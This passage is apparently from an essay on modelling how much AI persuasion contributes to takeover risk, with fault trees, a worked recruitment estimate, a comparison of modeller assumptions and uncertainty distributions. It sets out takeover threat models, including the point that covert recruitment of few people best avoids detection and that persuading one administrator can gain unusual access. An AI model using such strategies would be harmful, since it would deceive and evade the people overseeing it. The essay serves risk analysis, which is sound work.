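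The first estimate is easier for cyberattacks because they have a track record. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes its starting figures from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. No such record exists for estimating how often AI takeover attempts would succeed without persuasion, so both probabilities in the brackets are guesses.

There isn't an agreed method for making those guesses either. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw on a workshop with 22 experts and find no consensus on the state of the art. For catastrophic AI risks, people disagree about the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers. Engineers can list the ways a reactor part might fail, but there is no such list for a general-purpose AI in an open-ended environment.

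### Why the routes don't simply add up

Engineers use fault trees to work out how smaller failures combine into a disaster. They start with the disaster and work backwards, joining its causes with "and" where all of them are necessary and with "or" where any one is enough. The choice between "and" and "or" can affect the estimate more than the probabilities assigned to the causes.

Suppose an AI that wants to control a data centre has a 10 per cent chance of persuading an employee to help and an 8 per cent chance of breaking in by hacking. How much persuasion adds to the AI's overall chance of success depends on how the two combine.

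| How persuasion and hacking combine | Success with persuasion | Success without it | Contribution in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough, and they succeed independently | 17.2% | 8% | 9.2 |
| Either is enough, but hacking works only where persuasion would also work | 10% | 8% | 2 |
| Both are necessary, and they succeed independently | 0.8% | 0% | 0.8 |
| Both are necessary, and hacking works only where persuasion also works | 8% | 0% | 8 |

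In the second row, persuasion works in one case out of ten but adds only two percentage points, because hacking would usually have worked anyway. Money and automation can also replace persuasion.

Another problem is that adding up the probabilities of several routes to takeover can overstate the total risk, because the routes probably share conditions, such as careless developers. The sum is nearly right when the probabilities are small and independent. If two such routes have chances of 1 and 2 per cent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 2.98 per cent. But suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that developers are so careless that each of four routes would independently work 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise none works. Each route then has a 4 per cent chance of success, and the sum is 16 per cent, but the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 5 per cent.

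To measure how much persuasion contributes, an analyst also has to remove it from every route at once. Suppose an AI could get what it needs by persuading either a minister or an engineer, and both would certainly agree. Removing only one of these routes would not change the AI's chance of success, so an analyst who tested them one at a time would conclude that persuasion contributes nothing, even though the AI depends on it completely.

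### A worked estimate

The following estimate takes one route, recruitment from a mass audience, from exposure to takeover. All the inputs are illustrative.

1. The AI reaches 100 million people, and 1 per cent of them engage with it, which makes a million conversations.
2. The yield among those million is 1 in 10 million, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000. The data on extremist videos and spam leave room for a range this wide.
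3. One recruit in 100 is useful, meaning that they can provide access, property or something else the AI needs.
4. There is a 20 per cent chance that none of the million conversations leads to the plan's discovery in time. Each recruit also has a 0.2 per cent chance of giving it away.
5. If a useful recruit acts in secret, there is a 5 per cent chance that the institution fails to undo the damage and the AI takes over.
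6. There is a 30 per cent chance that the AI could have got the same help through money or hacking.
7. The chance that the AI makes the attempt at all is 10 per cent.

If R is the expected number of recruits and they join independently, the chance that the AI has at least one useful recruit and the plan stays secret is

0.2 × e^(−0.002R) × (1 − e^(−0.01R))

The first two terms give the chance of secrecy, and the last gives the chance of at least one useful recruit. Persuasion makes a difference only in the 70 per cent of cases where money and hacking would have failed, so the marginal contribution is this result × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.1.

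| | Low yield | Middle yield | High yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield among people who engage | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected recruits | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chance of at least one useful recruit | 0.1% | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| Chance that the plan stays secret | 20% | 19.6% | 2.7% |
| Chance of both | 0.02% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Marginal contribution | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 11,000 |

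The number of recruits grows 10,000-fold across the table, but the contribution grows only about 135-fold. Having a hundred times as many recruits as in the middle case adds little, because one useful recruit is enough and a thousand people are unlikely to keep a secret.

An AI with the high yield would do better to stop early. After 100,000 conversations, it would have about 100 recruits, a 63 per cent chance that at least one was useful and a 70 per cent chance of secrecy. The chance of both would be 44 per cent, and the marginal contribution would be about 1 in 650. A persuasive AI may therefore be most dangerous when it approaches few people, which is also when a company is least likely to notice it.

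Recruiting could also hurt the AI. Suppose discovery of the plan would get it shut down, ending its attempts at hacking and bribery too. In the middle case, recruiting would then lower its chance of getting the help it needs by any means from 30 per cent to about 7 per cent. An AI that understood this wouldn't recruit anyone, so persuasion would contribute nothing through this route. With the high yield and an early stop, recruiting would still raise its chance from 30 to 52 per cent.

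The calculation treats each recruit as working alone. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that an AI's real advantage would be coordination, because five fairly ordinary people with different skills could achieve a lot if they trusted each other through the AI. If useful help comes only from such teams, the chance of success would rise much more steeply with the number of recruits than it does here.

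### Three modellers and one experiment

Three modellers read about the contest between AI and human experts, in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI moved opinions by about 13 scale points. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is 0.52 SD. All three use the same simple model of an office in which the AI wants unusual access. Willingness to grant access follows a normal distribution, and without persuasion only people at least 3 SD above the average, about 1 in 740, would grant it. Persuasion raises everyone's willingness by the same amount, and each person decides independently.

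The modellers disagree about three things: the field discount, whom the AI has to persuade, and how much stronger later systems will be.

| | Modeller A | Modeller B | Modeller C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the experimental effect that remains | 9% | 14% | 100% |
| People the AI needs | Three particular officials | Any two of 20 administrators | Any one of 20 administrators |
| Effect of later systems compared with those tested | The same | Three times as large | Three times as large |
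| Increase in the chance of getting access | 1 in 700 million | 1 in 1,000 | 76 percentage points |

Each discount has some support. The 9 per cent is the ratio between covert and open persuasion in Kalla's eight-week experiment. Chen and colleagues got the 14 per cent as the median answer when they asked experts about video ads, and they kept 100 per cent for their chatbot.

To find out which choice matters most, we can let A and C exchange one assumption at a time.

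| Assumption they exchange | A's estimate becomes | C's estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 700 million | 76 points |
| Strength of later systems | 1 in 140 million | 9.7 points |
| Field discount | 1 in 3.6 million | 1.5 points |
| People the AI needs | 1 in 230 | 0.04 points |

Differing assumptions about the people the AI needs account for most of the gap, whichever modeller we start from. Replacing A's assumption with C's multiplies A's estimate by about 3 million, and the reverse swap divides C's by about 1,800. The effect is so large because A cubes a small probability, while C gives the AI 20 chances to succeed. The field discount, the subject of most of the debate about experiments, changes A's estimate about 200-fold and C's about 50-fold.

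A's result also depends heavily on whether the officials decide independently. If the second and third officials sign whatever the first has signed, A's estimate rises from 1 in 700 million to 1 in 4,500. That is a bigger change than dropping the field discount. Finding out how an organisation approves requests in practice could therefore improve an estimate more than another experiment on opinions.

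This ranking holds for the ranges in the table, but not for all ranges. If C thought later systems would be ten times as persuasive instead of three, the shift would be 5.2 SD. Even three particular officials would then all agree 96 per cent of the time, so the approval rules would hardly matter and the estimate would depend mainly on the extrapolation.

Some evidence suggests that such an increase couldn't come just from putting more claims into a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted its effect. The AI made about 37 claims when it could write freely and about 12 when they held it to human length and speed, and its effect was 4.2 points larger when it wrote freely. That is about 2.6 points for each doubling of claims. At that rate, tripling the effect from 13 to 39 points would take nearly 40,000 claims in one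 conversation, which is more than anyone could read.

A large increase would therefore have to come from something other than volume, such as a long relationship or control over what else the person reads. *Levels of superpersuasion* argues that a limited channel can constrain even a very intelligent AI. Such an AI may be unable to talk someone into a terrible act in 500 words, just as a superhuman chess program missing half its pieces would lose to a mediocre player. The essay says it would be surprising if an AI were more persuasive than a charismatic leader who could tailor the message to each person or appear in many copies. But C requires only that one administrator approve an odd request, not that anyone commit a terrible act.

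EleutherAI recommends using its own model of AI oversight in much the same way, to look for uncertainties that could reverse the forecast rather than to predict one likely future. The exchange between A and C reveals such an uncertainty in estimates of persuasion. Two people whose estimates differ by a factor of 500 million may disagree mostly about who can approve a request, even if they seem to disagree about human nature.

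### Best guesses and expected values

Each modeller entered a single number at every step, but their uncertainty about a yield might span a factor of ten in either direction. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity is normally distributed, is a common way to express this uncertainty. If the logarithm's standard deviation corresponds to a factor of ten, the true value has about a two-thirds chance of lying between a tenth of the median and ten times the median.

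The mean of such a distribution is higher than the median, because values far above the median pull it up more than values far below pull it down. The relation is

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. For a factor of ten, σ is about 2.3.

| Spread | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|
| A factor of 2 | 1.3 |
| A factor of 10 | 14 |
| A factor of 100 | About 40,000 |

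Suppose a company will pay for a safeguard only if persuasion adds at least 1 in 10,000 to the probability of takeover. Its analyst's best guess, the median, is 1 in 50,000, with a spread of one factor of ten. The company would reject the safeguard if it used the median, but pay for it if it used the mean, which is about 1 in 3,500.

For a decision about a single event, the mean is usually the right number, because an event's overall probability is the average over everything that might be true. The median is useful for judging whether the truth is more likely to lie above or below a given value. In this example, the true contribution has a seven-in-eight chance of being below the mean.

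The mean depends heavily on the values we know least about. With a spread of one factor of ten, about 85 per cent of the mean comes from the highest tenth of the distribution. An analyst with no new evidence can greatly raise the mean by widening the spread a little. A lognormal distribution also has no upper limit, whereas a probability can't exceed 1, so the table's last row would be absurd for most probabilities. An estimate should therefore give the median, the mean and the reason for the upper end of the range.

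*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how much this can change a conclusion. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that intelligent life is common and the absence of any sign of it. That expectation often comes from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations we could detect in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate of star formation and the share of suitable planets where life develops.

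In their simplest example, Sandberg and colleagues multiply nine factors that could each be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If each factor is 0.1, the chance of intelligent life at any star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 stars with intelligent life, and the chance that it has none is practically zero. Sandberg and colleagues instead drew a random value for each factor, multiplied them, and repeated this many times, a method known as Monte Carlo simulation. The galaxy was empty in 21 per cent of the runs, even though the average number of stars with intelligent life was still 100.

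With ranges that reflect what scientists know about the real factors, the mean was 27 million civilisations and the median was 0.32. An optimist citing the mean and a pessimist citing the median could therefore be using the same distribution. Much of the range comes from one factor, the share of suitable planets on which life begins.

The same method changes the worked estimate of recruitment. Suppose the yield could lie anywhere between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. The median is still 10 recruits, but the mean is 109. If the expected number were exactly 10, the AI would have only a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting no recruits at all. With the full range, that chance is about 20 per cent. Wide uncertainty therefore makes it more likely both that the AI recruits many people and that it recruits no one.

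The mean number of recruits is 11 times the median, but the marginal contribution to takeover risk, averaged over the whole range, is about 1 in 7,600, twice the figure for the median yield. The effect on takeover is smaller because the extra recruits in the upper part of the range often expose the plan. An analyst who enters only the mean or the median yield would miss this, so the whole distribution has to go through every step.

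Sandberg and colleagues also found that the absence of visible aliens mainly lowers the estimates of the factors that were already most uncertain. If we assume that civilisations would have spread to our part of the galaxy, the median share of planets with life falls by a factor of about 10^37, while the median lifetime of a civilisation hardly changes. Similarly, an auditor who searched a billion conversations without finding any recruits should lower their estimate of the yield or of the probability of an attempt, but not of the number of users. How far to lower it depends on whether the auditor would have recognised a recruit.

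The comparison with astronomy is weakest where inputs are correlated. Sandberg and colleagues treat their factors as uncorrelated and report that two possible correlations have only modest effects. With AI, one cause could affect nearly every input. A more capable system would probably persuade more people and leave fewer traces, which would make the upper end of the range more likely. It would also be better at hacking, which would reduce the contribution of persuasion.

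### Where estimates go wrong

Analysts who want to be careful often lower each probability a little, which can make the product far too low. If an analyst enters 30 per cent for each of six steps and the true figure is 60 per cent, the product is 64 times too low. Arguments that a system is safe have the opposite weakness, because small chances of failure in each part can add up to a large one. If safety requires ten safeguards to work, and each independently works 99 per cent of the time, all ten work together only about 90 per cent of the time. Murray and colleagues point out that high confidence in an overall safety claim therefore requires extremely high confidence in each part.

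A product of probabilities also covers only the route to takeover that the analyst wrote down. Splitting that route into more steps makes it look less likely, but doesn't make it harder for the AI to find another one. If there are 20 independent routes and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 2 per cent. An estimate for one route is therefore a lower limit on the probability of takeover by any route, assuming its inputs are right.

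Analysts who don't want to assume that the steps are independent can use a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities influence which others, with a probability for each combination. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also lists copulas, functions that describe how several uncertain quantities vary together. These tools make an assumption explicit but do not provide evidence for it. Jackson and colleagues warn that large Bayesian networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to give well-calibrated numbers for them.

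Analysts can easily discount for the same thing twice when the inputs come from different studies. In the worked estimate, the yield applies only to the 1 per cent of people who engage. A yield measured among everyone reached already accounts for low engagement, so multiplying it by 1 per cent would make the estimated number of recruits 100 times too low.

Hackenburg and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the average effect in a persuasion experiment is a ceiling or a floor, though readers also tend to treat it as one or the other. Some call it a ceiling because people outside the laboratory can ignore the AI, but the persuaders in the study were strangers, and messages can be unusually effective within an existing relationship. Others call it a floor because later systems will be better, but the participants had chosen to take part and chatted for a median of 14 minutes, and people who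 wouldn't agree to that may respond differently.

These questions can help in judging someone else's estimate:

1. Is the result the probability of takeover, or of an earlier step such as gaining access?
2. What could the AI achieve without persuasion, and did the analyst subtract it?
3. Whom does the AI have to persuade, and can any one of them stop it?
4. Does each rate apply to the people it is multiplied by?
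5. Which inputs would rise or fall together, and does the calculation allow for that?
6. Is the headline figure a median or a mean, and what supports the upper end of the range?
7. Did the experts give their numbers soon after a widely reported failure? *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* warns that such events can carry too much weight.
8. Which single input would reverse the decision if it changed within its plausible range?
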